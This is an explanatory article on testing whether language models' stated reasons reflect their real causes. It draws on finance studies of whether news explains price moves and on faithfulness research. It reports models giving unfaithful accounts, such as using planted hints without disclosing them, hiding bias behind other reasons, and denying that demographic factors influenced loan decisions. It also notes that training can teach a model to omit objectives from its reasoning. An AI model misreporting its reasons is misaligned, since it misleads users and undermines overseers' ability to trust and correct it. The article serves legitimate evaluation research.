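# Testing whether an AI model's stated reasons are real causes: methods from finance and from faithfulness research

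## When a stated reason is the real cause

A stated reason for an event or a choice can convince people without being true. AI researchers face this problem with large language models, which will generate reasons for almost any answer if a user asks. Financial economists faced it earlier, with news reports that attribute each day's rise or fall in prices to some cause. Both fields have developed tests of whether a stated reason was the real cause, and the tests are similar enough that the financial ones help explain the ones for models.

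On Monday 15 December 2003, American stock markets opened for the first time since the news that US forces had captured Saddam Hussein, the deposed president of Iraq. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, rose 97 points within minutes but closed down 19.34 points, or 0.2%. Three news reports explained these moves differently. *Investors Take Profits After Early Rally Fades*, in the Los Angeles Times, said stocks rose at the opening "in reaction to Saddam Hussein's capture" and attributed the later fall to profit-taking and a sales warning from the retailer Wal-Mart. Goto (2003), in *Limited market rally on Saddam capture* for the news agency UPI, wrote that the capture "actually pushed U.S. share prices lower". The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, said stocks went "into a tailspin" because Wall Street realised that the capture had little to do with American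 markets.

These reports don't strictly contradict each other, since news can lift prices in the morning and disappoint investors by the afternoon. But reporters could have cited the capture whichever way prices went, so citing it didn't explain why they went one way and not the other. Other causes were also possible. An analyst quoted in the Sun Journal thought the early rally owed more to short-covering, in which traders who have bet on a fall buy shares back to close their bets. Goto also reported that gold and oil prices were dropping steadily because of the arrest, but by the close gold was down only 20 cents an ounce and crude oil was up 14 cents a barrel. Each report may be partly true, but readers can't tell how much of it is. On other days, prices move sharply with no identifiable news at all.

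### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. The model can write its reasons before or after its answer.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem (5² + 12² = 169, so the side is 13 cm) and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. These steps are already in the text when the model produces its answer, so it can use them to calculate the result. But the model may have reached 30 by some other internal route, in which case the written steps did not cause the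 answer.

A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer. Users usually ask for it after the model has answered, so the answer is already part of the text and the model writes an explanation that fits it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also count chains of thought as self-explanations. They doubt that a model really looks back at how it reached its answer. They argue that it produces the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, and has no information about that process to consult. This argument is based on how the systems work, and it doesn't settle whether a model might have some partial access to its own workings. They also point out that asking for reasons can change the answer, since earlier work found that it affects accuracy.

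### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems convincing to a reader, without being faithful. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 for keeping the two apart, because people who rate explanations by how sensible they sound are measuring only plausibility.

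Plausibility varies with the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a layperson finds a diagnosis convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, because it concerns only the model. It also doesn't require a right answer, since a model can get a question wrong and accurately describe the bad reasoning that led it there. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is more worrying, and studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite found that such explanations often persuade people. A third property, simulatability, is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to new inputs from its explanation.

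Researchers also treat plausible explanations as faithful ones. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from roughly the year to June 2025 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort them by how much they relied on chain of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too small a sample to support a firm conclusion. The overall figure is an estimate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, but the practice would be rare only if that estimate were far too high.

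### Four ways for a stated reason to fail

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. That explanation could be unfaithful in any of these ways:

| Failure | What really happened with the loan |
|---|---|
| A false cause | Income had no effect. The same application with twice the income meets the same refusal. |
| A true cause omitted | Income counted, but so did the applicant's postcode, which the explanation leaves out. |
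| A minor cause presented as the main one | Income counted a little. Two missed payments counted far more, and the explanation mentions them in passing. |
| Reasons written after the answer was settled | The model was going to refuse before it got to income, and brought income in as support. |

The failure in the bottom row is called post hoc rationalization, which means composing reasons to support an answer already reached by other means. It is a fault in how the reasons arose, so it can occur together with any of the other failures, and a rationalization could even name the right cause by luck. A related term, confabulation, means making up a sincere-sounding account of causes without having access to them.

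The market reports may present a minor cause as the main one. The Sun Journal opened its story with second thoughts about the capture and reported only further down that Wal-Mart, which fell 3.4%, was leading the Dow lower.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Barez and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it partly used a kind of look-up table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues class this as an omission because the model didn't mention the look-up, but the carrying could equally be called a false cause.

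### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Under their standard, a chain of thought has to be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified description of the computation that keeps the parts that mattered. It doesn't have to report every internal calculation.

Causal relevance applies to the individual steps of an explanation. If replacing a step with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. The more freely one can change a step without affecting the conclusion, the more trivial that step is.

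Causal dependence means that the conclusion came from the reasoning. Steps can be logically correct without having led to the conclusion, as when a person has an ulterior motive. In the triangle problem, suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the added line. That line is a planted hint, a cue to a particular answer that a tester puts in the prompt to see whether the model uses it and reports doing so.

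To be complete, the reasoning must state all the critical causes. Using the hint without mentioning it breaks this requirement too, so one behaviour can break several at once.

Soundness means that reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic or law. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 when it adds up the sides, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps literally would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, but the model gets the correct answer, 30. That answer must have come from some computation that the model never wrote down.

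Soundness, however, doesn't fit well with the other three criteria. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation by the paper's own definition. The paper calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then calls all four criteria jointly necessary. The argument for including soundness is that people want explanations they can follow and use, and unsound ones serve them badly. It seems better to judge faithfulness by relevance, dependence and completeness, and to treat soundness as a merit of the reasoning and an unsound step as a warning sign.

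Those three requirements cover most of the failures in the loan example. A false cause fails relevance, an omitted cause fails completeness, and a rationalization fails dependence. None of them covers a minor cause presented as the main one, but the paper's short summary of faithfulness does, because it also requires an explanation to describe correctly how the important factors relate to one another.

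### The human precedent

Psychologists had been arguing for decades about the gap between people's stated reasons and the real causes of their judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for their reasons they report what seems a likely cause. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) called the article's legacy mixed, because almost everyone in the field cited it but no experimental programme continued it. One difficulty was that the classic evidence came from the answers of whole groups, so it could show that reasons and causes diverged overall but not which people had misstated their reasons.

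Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen picture and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including what people said in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but using faces that looked less alike made no difference. The experimenters named the effect choice blindness.

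Most participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other face. A few held a picture of a solemn face but praised the smile of the face they had originally chosen, so their reports kept traces of the real choice. Three raters, who did not know which reports were which, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. The scores for swapped choices matched those for real ones, so how a reason sounded gave little indication of whether it was invented.

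Researchers now dispute whether the participants were really fooled. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the later interviews had ruled out people noticing the swap but being afraid to say so. To avoid relying on what people said, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran computer versions of the task with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and the researchers conclude that people detect the swap and hesitate to mention it. Participants had five seconds to look at the swapped picture and no conjuring was involved, so the swap may have been easier to notice. Wider pupils also show that something registered, but not that the person knew about the swap.

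If Grassi and colleagues are right, some of what looked like confabulation was closer to politeness, though the reasons given were still not the causes of the choice. Likewise, an unfaithful explanation from a model doesn't show whether the model lacked access to the cause or had access and left it out.

Barez and colleagues think models' stated reasons should meet a stricter standard than people's, and two of their arguments are persuasive. First, training can teach a model, on purpose or by accident, to leave an objective out of its written reasoning, and people don't ordinarily learn to talk that way. Second, researchers can inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality would forbid with a person.

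### Where the market comparison breaks down

The reporters of December 2003 were explaining other people's behaviour with no inside view of the traders, and a story about the closing prices could not have caused those prices. A model's chain of thought describes the model's own behaviour and may be part of what produces the answer. Some researchers hold that on hard problems it has to be, because the model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps. A self-explanation written after the answer is more like the reporters' story, though it might draw on some inside knowledge that no journalist has.

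A price change and a model's answer can each have several causes. Thousands of people trade for different reasons, so a day's price change may have no single cause. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may work out 24 ÷ 3 by recalling the fact, using the multiplication table and doing the division, all in parallel, and then write down only one of these routes. Researchers can at least record a model's internal activity. One way to study it is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations.

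The most important difference for testing is that a market day happens only once. Nobody can rerun 15 December 2003 with Saddam Hussein still in hiding. Economists instead use an event study, which measures how far a price moved around a dated event beyond what they would have expected without it. This excess, called the abnormal return, is only as accurate as the estimate of the expected move. Someone testing a model can observe the alternative directly. They can make a counterfactual edit, which changes one part of the input, such as the applicant's income or postcode, and see whether the answer changes. They can also reverse the question and see whether the model gives equally good reasons for the opposite answer. Both fields also use placebo tests, in which the alleged cause is absent or irrelevant, to learn how often a method reports a cause anyway.

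Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and that removing a comma can be enough to change the output. If the refusal turns into an approval after one edit to the income line, income may have been the cause, or the model may already have been close to approving. To tell which, a tester has to run the original application many times, and then many more times with edits that shouldn't matter.

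## What finance found when it checked market stories against events

To find out whether news moves prices, an economist can either list events and measure what prices did on those dates, or pick out the days when prices moved most and look for a cause. Reporters work backward from the price move every evening, much as a model's self-explanation works backward from its answer.

A researcher who works backward from a price move can easily find a story to fit it, because the direction of the move is already known and almost every day brings both good and bad news. This search also misses days when similar news came out and prices didn't move. An event study works forward from events to prices. It avoids this selective search if the researcher fixes the list of events before looking at prices, because events with no effect then stay on the list and count against the claim that such events move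 prices. But it can only test causes that someone thought to list.

### How much of the market's movement news can explain

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, worked in both directions on the American stock market as a whole. They began with economic statistics. Investors have already allowed for whatever they could foresee, so only the unforeseen part of a statistic counts as news. To isolate it, they took monthly figures from 1926 to 1985 for dividends, industrial production, the money supply, long and short interest rates, inflation and stock market volatility. They forecast each series from the earlier values of all seven and treated the forecast errors as surprises:

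figure for the month = forecast from earlier months + surprise

stock return = a + b₁ × surprise₁ + … + b₇ × surprise₇ + remainder

The usual measure of success is R-squared, the share of the variance in returns that the explanatory variables account for:

R-squared = 1 − (variance of the remainder ÷ variance of the return)

Adjusted for the number of variables, the R² was about 0.19, so these surprises accounted for roughly a fifth of the market's movement.

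Investors may learn something in March that shows up in the statistics only in May. Cutler and colleagues therefore tried a looser method, which related returns to past, current and future values of the same series. Past values alone explained less than 5% of the variance. Adding the current month raised the figure to between 14% and 29%, depending on how many past months they included, and adding the next two months raised it to between 29% and 39%. They concluded that economic news can hardly explain more than a third of the variance. Even that estimate may be too high, because a rise in share prices can itself lift the economy a little later, and the method then counts the effect as a cause. But the method also misses news about the distant future, which could make the estimate too low.

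Wars and elections don't appear in monthly statistics, so Cutler and colleagues also listed 49 major events between 1941 and 1987. They started from the World Almanac's chronology and dropped events that seemed unlikely to matter to investors. They then kept only events that had been the lead story in the New York Times and that its business pages had described as affecting the market. The last filter favours events that reporters had already connected with a price move, so the selection partly works backward from price moves to events. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it should exaggerate the market's reaction.

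The market's reaction was still modest. The S&P index moved by an average of 1.46%, up or down, on the event days, compared with 0.56% on all days in the period. It fell 4.37% on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But it rose 0.11% when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and 0.02% on the first trading day after the killing of US Marines in Lebanon in 1983.

The standard deviation of returns, a measure of their spread, was 2.08% on event days and 0.82% on all days. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an event day had about 6.4 times the variance of an average day (2.08² ÷ 0.82²). But there were only 49 event days in more than four decades of trading, so they made up less than 3% of the total variance. Cutler and colleagues note that if every day brought as much news as these did, annual returns would have a standard deviation of 32% instead of the actual 13%.

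They then turned round and worked backward from the 50 largest daily moves since 1946, noting the reason that the New York Times gave for each. Here are some of them:

| Date | Change in the S&P index | Reason in the New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 1946 | −6.73% | "no basic reason for the assault on prices" |
| 6 November 1946 | −4.31% | Profit-taking; Republican election victories, which pointed to deflation |
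| 3 November 1948 | −4.61% | Truman's defeat of Dewey, the Republican candidate for president |
| 26 September 1955 | −6.62% | President Eisenhower's heart attack |
| 29 June 1962 | +3.44% | Prices had fallen so far that a rally was due |
| May 1970 | +5.02% | Rumours of a new economic policy, but "no fundamental reason" |
| 30 November 1982 | +3.23% | Analysts "at a loss to explain" a jump in the last two hours |
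| 19 October 1987 | −20.47% | Worry about the dollar and the trade deficit |

Some of these explanations are credible. A president's heart attack, for example, is sudden and plausibly matters to investors. The two election explanations are less convincing together, because Republican victories were used to explain a fall in 1946 and a Republican defeat was used to explain one in 1948. They could both be right, since circumstances differed, but they have the same weakness as the stories about Saddam Hussein's capture.

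On most of the 50 days, Cutler and colleagues judged that the news in the press wasn't particularly important, and they found no better explanation in newspapers from the days just before and after. They said it was impossible to disprove that investors were reacting to news researchers never saw, but they doubted it because news big enough to reprice the whole market would almost surely leave traces in statistics or in the press. They suggested instead that many investors treat the current price as a guide to value and don't form their own estimate, so a small shift in buying or selling can move prices a lot.

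Cornell (2013), in *What Moves Stock Prices*, repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012, when far more financial news was available. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, Cornell found it, if anything, harder to tie the 50 largest moves to news that could justify their size, with exceptions such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Fourteen of the 50 fell on pairs of consecutive days, and in nearly all of those pairs the second move reversed the first. A large move should mean that investors have revised their view of companies' long-run prospects, and it would be odd for them to undo that revision the next day.

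### Jumps within the trading day

Daily figures are coarse, since a price can jump at a company's announcement and drift back by the close. Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, matched prices minute by minute with news from the Dow Jones wire. They counted a jump whenever

|r(t)| > s × m(t)

where r(t) is the return over one minute, m(t) is the average size of one-minute returns over a 120-minute window, and s is a threshold, which they usually set at 4. For 163 stocks over 149 trading days they found 177,674 jumps, or seven to eight per stock per day. (They give the number of stocks as 166 in one place, but their averages fit 163.) The wire carried only 6,443 relevant items about the same companies. If each item had set off one jump, news would account for less than 4% of them.

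That percentage depends heavily on the threshold. Because m(t) measures recent activity, a small price change counts as a jump if the market has been quiet. Doubling s to 8 leaves about a tenth as many jumps, and the same calculation then gives about 36%. News accompanies a larger share of the biggest jumps, because the number of jumps with news falls more slowly than the number without as the threshold rises. But starting from the news instead of the jumps still showed a weak link between them. A jump was only about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after a news item, so most items had no visible effect.

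A surprise about inflation or oil could also move many stocks together. Joulin and colleagues generously assumed that important economic news was behind every case in which about a tenth of the stocks jumped in the same minute. These collective jumps included only 13% of the individual jumps, and adding jumps shared across an industry raised the figure to 21%.

Their more interesting evidence comes from what happened after each jump. Volatility, the typical size of price changes, rises at a jump and then dies away:

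excess volatility after t minutes ∝ t^(−β)

β was about 1 after jumps with news and about ½ after jumps without news. Between the first minute and the hundredth, the excess therefore falls to a hundredth of its starting level after a news jump, but only to a tenth after a jump without news. If the wire had missed the news behind the unexplained jumps, the excess should decay at the same rate after both kinds. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) concludes that the two kinds come from different mechanisms. Its suggestion that traders stay nervous for longer when nobody can say what happened is a guess. The difference in decay, however, is better evidence than another reading of the newspapers because it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of the day.

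The unexplained jumps may still have had a cause, and Joulin and colleagues think it lies in trading itself. At any moment, the shares on offer through the exchange are worth perhaps a ten-thousandth of the company or less. If dealers grow cautious and withdraw their offers, an ordinary run of orders can move the price sharply. The researchers present this as a conjecture, but they did rule out the rival explanation that very large trades cause the jumps. When they compared individual trades, the largest price changes hardly ever coincided with the largest volumes. Newspapers would never report a cause of this kind. Similarly, a model's answer may depend on a feature of its internal workings that no user would think of as a reason.

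The study uses minute-by-minute data from trading hours only, so it misses the news released when the market is closed, which is when companies tend to announce their biggest surprises, such as earnings. *Information, trading, and volatility*, a later paper by Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, found that news identified as relevant accounted for 49.6% of company-specific price movement overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours.

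### Better measurement, stronger links

A weak link between a cause and a price may mean that the cause does little, or that the researcher measured it badly. Orange juice is the clearest example. In *Orange Juice and Weather*, Roll (1984) chose the market in frozen concentrated juice because more than 98% of American production came from the area around Orlando, Florida. Weather there affects the crop, but juice prices can't affect the weather. Weather was the most frequent topic of press stories about oranges, yet surprises in temperature (differences between the forecast and the actual temperature) explained only 1% to 4% of the variance in the price of juice futures, which are contracts for later delivery.

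Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, argued that the calculation hid the weather's effect by treating every degree alike, which averaged the few days that matter with the many that don't. A drop from 30 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit can ruin the orange crop, while a drop from 80 to 50 does no harm. When they looked only at temperatures around freezing, weather explained about half of the price variance. At other temperatures it explained none, as expected. Freezing days made up 4.5% of the winter but contained two-thirds of its price variation. Much of the rest of the year's price movement also had identifiable sources. For example, over 40% of the variance in autumn fell on the single day in October when the US Department of Agriculture published its first forecast of the crop.

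Testers can easily make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose the bank's model from the earlier loan example uses income only when it falls below some threshold. A tester who raises an income already well above that threshold will see no change in the decision, and may wrongly conclude that the stated reason was false.

Roll (1988), in *R²*, found a similar puzzle in the shares of large companies. Even with hindsight, movements in the whole economy and in a company's industry explained only about 35% of the variance in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. R-squared, the proportion explained, hardly rose when Roll removed all the dates around reports in the financial press, although a company's shares should follow the market more closely when there is no news about the company.

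Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, suspected that most of the "news" was irrelevant. They had software read over 1.9 million Dow Jones stories from 2000 to 2009 about companies in the S&P 500 index. It used thousands of hand-written rules to pick out definite events, such as an acquisition, a lawsuit or a change in an analyst's recommendation. They discarded stories that merely reported a change in the share price, which is a sensible precaution, because such a story will always coincide with a price change and explains nothing. Then they fitted the market model, return on the share = a + b × return on the market + remainder, separately for three kinds of day:

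| Kind of day | Number of company-days | Median R-squared | Variance of returns, relative to days without news | Next day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 696,985 | 33% | 1 | 3.7% of the move reverses |
| News, but no identified event | 374,194 | 30% | 1.2 | 2.9% reverses |
| Identified event | 158,180 | 16% | 2.2 | The move continues by 0.7% |

The low R-squared on event days is the result Roll had looked for. R-squared measures how much of a share's movement comes from the market as a whole, so it should fall when the company's own news moves the share. Days with vague or irrelevant stories looked almost exactly like days with no stories, which explains why Roll, who could not sort the stories this way, saw so little difference between days with news and days without.

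Later price moves support the same reading. After an extreme move without news, prices drifted back by about 0.4% over the next two weeks, which suggests that part of the move had no lasting basis. After an extreme move on an event day, prices moved slightly further in the same direction the next day and then showed no clear trend.

This evidence is strong but leaves some doubt about the direction of causation. Boudoukh and colleagues matched each day's return, from one close to the next, with stories published up to half an hour before the close. If an analyst cut a recommendation at two o'clock because the share had dropped that morning, the data would show the cut as the cause of the drop. Some investors may also have information on days without public news. Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, explain Roll's puzzle by selective disclosure, in which companies first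 tell favoured investors, whose trades move the price before the announcement.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (2022), Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure all of these sources at once. They attribute 37% of the variance in share returns to public news about the company, 24% to private information that reaches the price through trading, 8% to information about the whole market and 31% to noise. The split depends on a statistical model of how each source behaves, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. If they are roughly right, public news is a major cause of price moves, but most of the variance has other causes.

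### Reading the next day's newspapers

These studies mostly bypass the reporters. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues went back to the newspapers on a much larger scale than Cutler and colleagues. They took all 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 on which the American market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. These jumps made up 3.5% of trading days but half of the total variance, measured as the sum of squared daily returns. With 18 other countries included, the study covers more than 8,000 jumps.

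Over 45 people read what leading newspapers had published about each jump before the market next opened. New readers studied a coding guide, attended two half-day training sessions and took a test on 50 articles that Baker and colleagues had coded. Those who failed did no further work. For each article, a reader chose a main reason from 17 categories, one of which was "Unknown & No Explanation", and could add a secondary reason. The reader also scored how confident the journalist sounded and how easy the article was to classify, and copied out the key passage. Most American jumps received eight to ten readings across four to six newspapers.

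The readers had to deal with differing newspaper accounts of the market's 5% rise on 26 December 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported that investors were at a loss to explain it. The New York Times pointed to strong holiday shopping. The Los Angeles Times offered three explanations, including a report that American officials would travel to China.

For jumps since 1980, two people reading about the same jump in the Wall Street Journal chose the same detailed category 78% of the time, so the coding was fairly reliable. Across readings from all the newspapers, agreement fell to 58%, and for jumps before 1980 it was 46%. Random choices in the same proportions would have agreed 19% and 13% of the time, respectively. The reporters therefore agreed far more often than chance, but for a large share of jumps, different newspapers gave different causes.

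Newspapers attributed about 24% of American jumps to economic news, the most common category, 11% to company earnings and 8% to monetary policy. They gave no explanation for 17%. The unexplained share has fallen from about 35% to 10% over roughly 90 years in both the United States and Britain. Baker and colleagues attribute the decline to better economic statistics, more openness from companies, cheaper communication and more professional financial journalism.

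The fall could also mean that reporters have become readier to supply a reason, not better informed. If they were simply making up more reasons, agreement between newspapers shouldn't rise. After allowing for chance, it rose from about 38% of the possible maximum before 1980 to 49% since. This favours the explanation that reporters are better informed but doesn't prove it, because reporters who call the same few analysts would also agree more.

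Baker and colleagues also applied the method to a small random sample of ordinary trading days. In that sample, 43% of the next-day accounts offered no explanation, so more than half did. Reporters give reasons less often when the move is smaller. Since 1945, 17.2% of accounts gave no reason for moves between 2% and 2.5%, compared with 9.6% for bigger moves. If reporters explain most ordinary days, the presence of an explanation is poor evidence that anything in particular happened, though small moves have causes too and some of the reasons given may well be correct.

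### Checking the reporters' reasons

The coding so far records only the reasons journalists gave. To find out whether those reasons were right, Baker and colleagues checked them against evidence from outside the articles.

If reporters identify causes correctly, jumps that they attribute to monetary policy should cluster around meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Such jumps were about 3.5 percentage points more frequent on the last day of a meeting or the day after than on other days. Jumps attributed to elections also clustered after elections, and those attributed to economic news were more frequent on the days of major statistical releases, though by only about half a percentage point. This clustering is weak evidence that the reporters' reasons are true, because reporters know the calendar too. A reporter who blamed the Federal Reserve for any jump on a meeting day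 would produce the same pattern.

The next check was whether particular industries' shares moved as the reported reason implied. Good news about government bank rescues should lift bank shares more than the market, and news of a longer war should hurt arms makers less. Among 339 jumps between 1960 and 2016, Baker and colleagues found 115 cases in which the reported reason implied something about a particular industry, 38 of them about banks. Where the reason implied a stronger reaction from banks, their shares moved about 80% more, relative to the market, than they normally would. It is harder for a reporter to produce this match just by naming whatever event was scheduled that day, but a reporter writing in the evening can see which shares rose most and may pick the story to fit.

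The most convincing evidence comes from later volatility, because reporters writing that evening could not have known what the next two weeks would bring. Markets were calmer after jumps that reporters attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps, even when Baker and colleagues controlled for the size and direction of the jump and for earlier volatility. Over ten trading days, the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. So the reported reasons contain real information about the day, but they could do so without naming the cause of the jump. A cut in interest rates might calm investors for weeks even if something else had pushed prices up that afternoon.

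The timing of price moves within the day gives some support to newspapers' explanations. On 18 April 2001 the market jumped by more than 3% after the Federal Reserve announced a surprise cut in interest rates, and newspapers confidently named the cut as the cause. In general, when newspapers gave a clearer and more consistent reason for a move, more of the day's movement fell within a single 15-minute period. An abrupt move just after an announcement has fewer other possible causes than a slow drift.

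Together, the checks make it hard to believe that the reasons are merely invented, at least for the clearer jumps. They also fit with the more pessimistic findings of Cutler and colleagues better than one might expect. For the 50 moves in that earlier study, the two teams assigned the same main reason 65% of the time. Cutler and colleagues asked whether the news was important enough to justify the move, while Baker and colleagues asked whether reporters had picked out the right trigger and explicitly set aside the size of the moves. Newspapers attributed the market's 2.9% fall on 2 July 2009 to an unexpectedly bad jobs report, and the market did drop as soon as it opened. Even if the report triggered the fall, explaining why it was 2.9% and not 0.5% would require looking at what prices did after other bad jobs reports.

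## Turning an explanation into a claim that can be tested

A bad jobs report can explain why a market fell without explaining why it fell so far. Whether an explanation is right depends on which alternative it has to rule out, but most explanations in ordinary prose leave that alternative unstated and are vague about how much each cause mattered. Before testing a model's explanation, a tester therefore has to rewrite it as separate causal claims, each of which an observation could refute.

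### The parts of a causal claim

A testable claim names a factor, which way it pushed the answer, how much it mattered, and the alternative answer it is meant to rule out. Philosophers call this alternative the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because it was a reason to do either. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies the idea to hiring. A degree may explain why a company hired someone instead of leaving the post empty, but not why it preferred that person to a rival with the same degree.

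Take the bank's model again. Suppose it rejects a loan and writes: "I recommend rejection, mainly because the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. Two missed payments last year were a further concern." Those two sentences contain at least five claims, and their silence about everything else implies another:

| Part of the claim | What the explanation commits the model to | Observation that would refute it |
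|---|---|---|
| Factor | Income affected the decision | The rejection rate is the same across a wide range of incomes |
| Direction | A higher income would have made rejection less likely | Rejections become more common as income rises |
| Importance | Income mattered more than the missed payments | Clearing the missed payments prevents more rejections than raising income to a typical level |
| Alternative | Low income is why the model rejected the loan instead of approving it | With a higher income, the model asks for a guarantor but still doesn't approve |
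| Second factor | The missed payments also counted | The rejection rate is the same without them |
| Silence | Nothing else, such as the postcode, had much influence | Changing only the postcode changes the rejection rate |

Importance is the hardest of these to test because the result depends on the size of the edits. It would be unfair to compare raising income by $10 with clearing both missed payments. The tester has to choose comparable edits in advance, for example by moving each factor to the value of a typical approved applicant. Another reasonable choice might produce a different ranking of the factors.

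American lenders already have to make claims like these. Under an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a creditor that denies an application must disclose the principal reasons. A CFPB document adds that those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that named only a factor with a trivial effect on the decision would not be giving the principal reasons.

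In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the first case but was outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. The ratio was identical, so it can't explain why the decisions differed. The difference in a single pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

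Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each factor in a question, they compare its effect on the answers with the effect that the explanations imply:

actual effect = average over edits of D(answers after the edit ‖ answers before it)

implied effect = share of explanations that present the factor as a cause

faithfulness = correlation between the two, across the factors in the question

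D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old woman to the 26-year-old man in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender, and the researchers treat this omission as a claim that gender had no influence.

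Their score does not test every claim in the loan table. The divergence has no sign, so an explanation that got a factor's direction backwards would score no worse. The score also uses frequency as a stand-in for importance, so a factor described as minor in every explanation counts as much as one described as decisive in every explanation.

### Mention and dependence

The tester also has to decide whether a text makes a given claim. The tester can score mention, which requires only that the factor appears in the text, or dependence, which is stricter and requires the text to present the factor as a reason for the answer. For example, "The applicant earns $2,400 a month and wants a five-year loan" mentions income but doesn't present it as a reason.

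Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as disclosed if the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, but not if the reasoning merely repeats it. This suits their purpose of finding influences that the reasoning doesn't address, but in a test of faithfulness, denying an influence is worse than saying nothing about it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted loan applicants' demographic background and called it irrelevant to the lending decision. If the background changed the decision anyway, that statement is a false causal claim, and a tester who counts it as disclosure would mistake unfaithful reasoning for faithful reasoning.

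Scoring only the cases in which a factor changed the answer would also let a model pass by mentioning every factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this by scoring whether the explanation mentions an edited factor when the edit changed the decision and omits it when the edit made no difference.

The result also depends on which text the tester scores. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a planted hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in about 88% of them, but the answer shown to the user acknowledged it in only 33%. For one model in a related study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the figures were 93% and 0%.

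### How much the scoring rule changes the result

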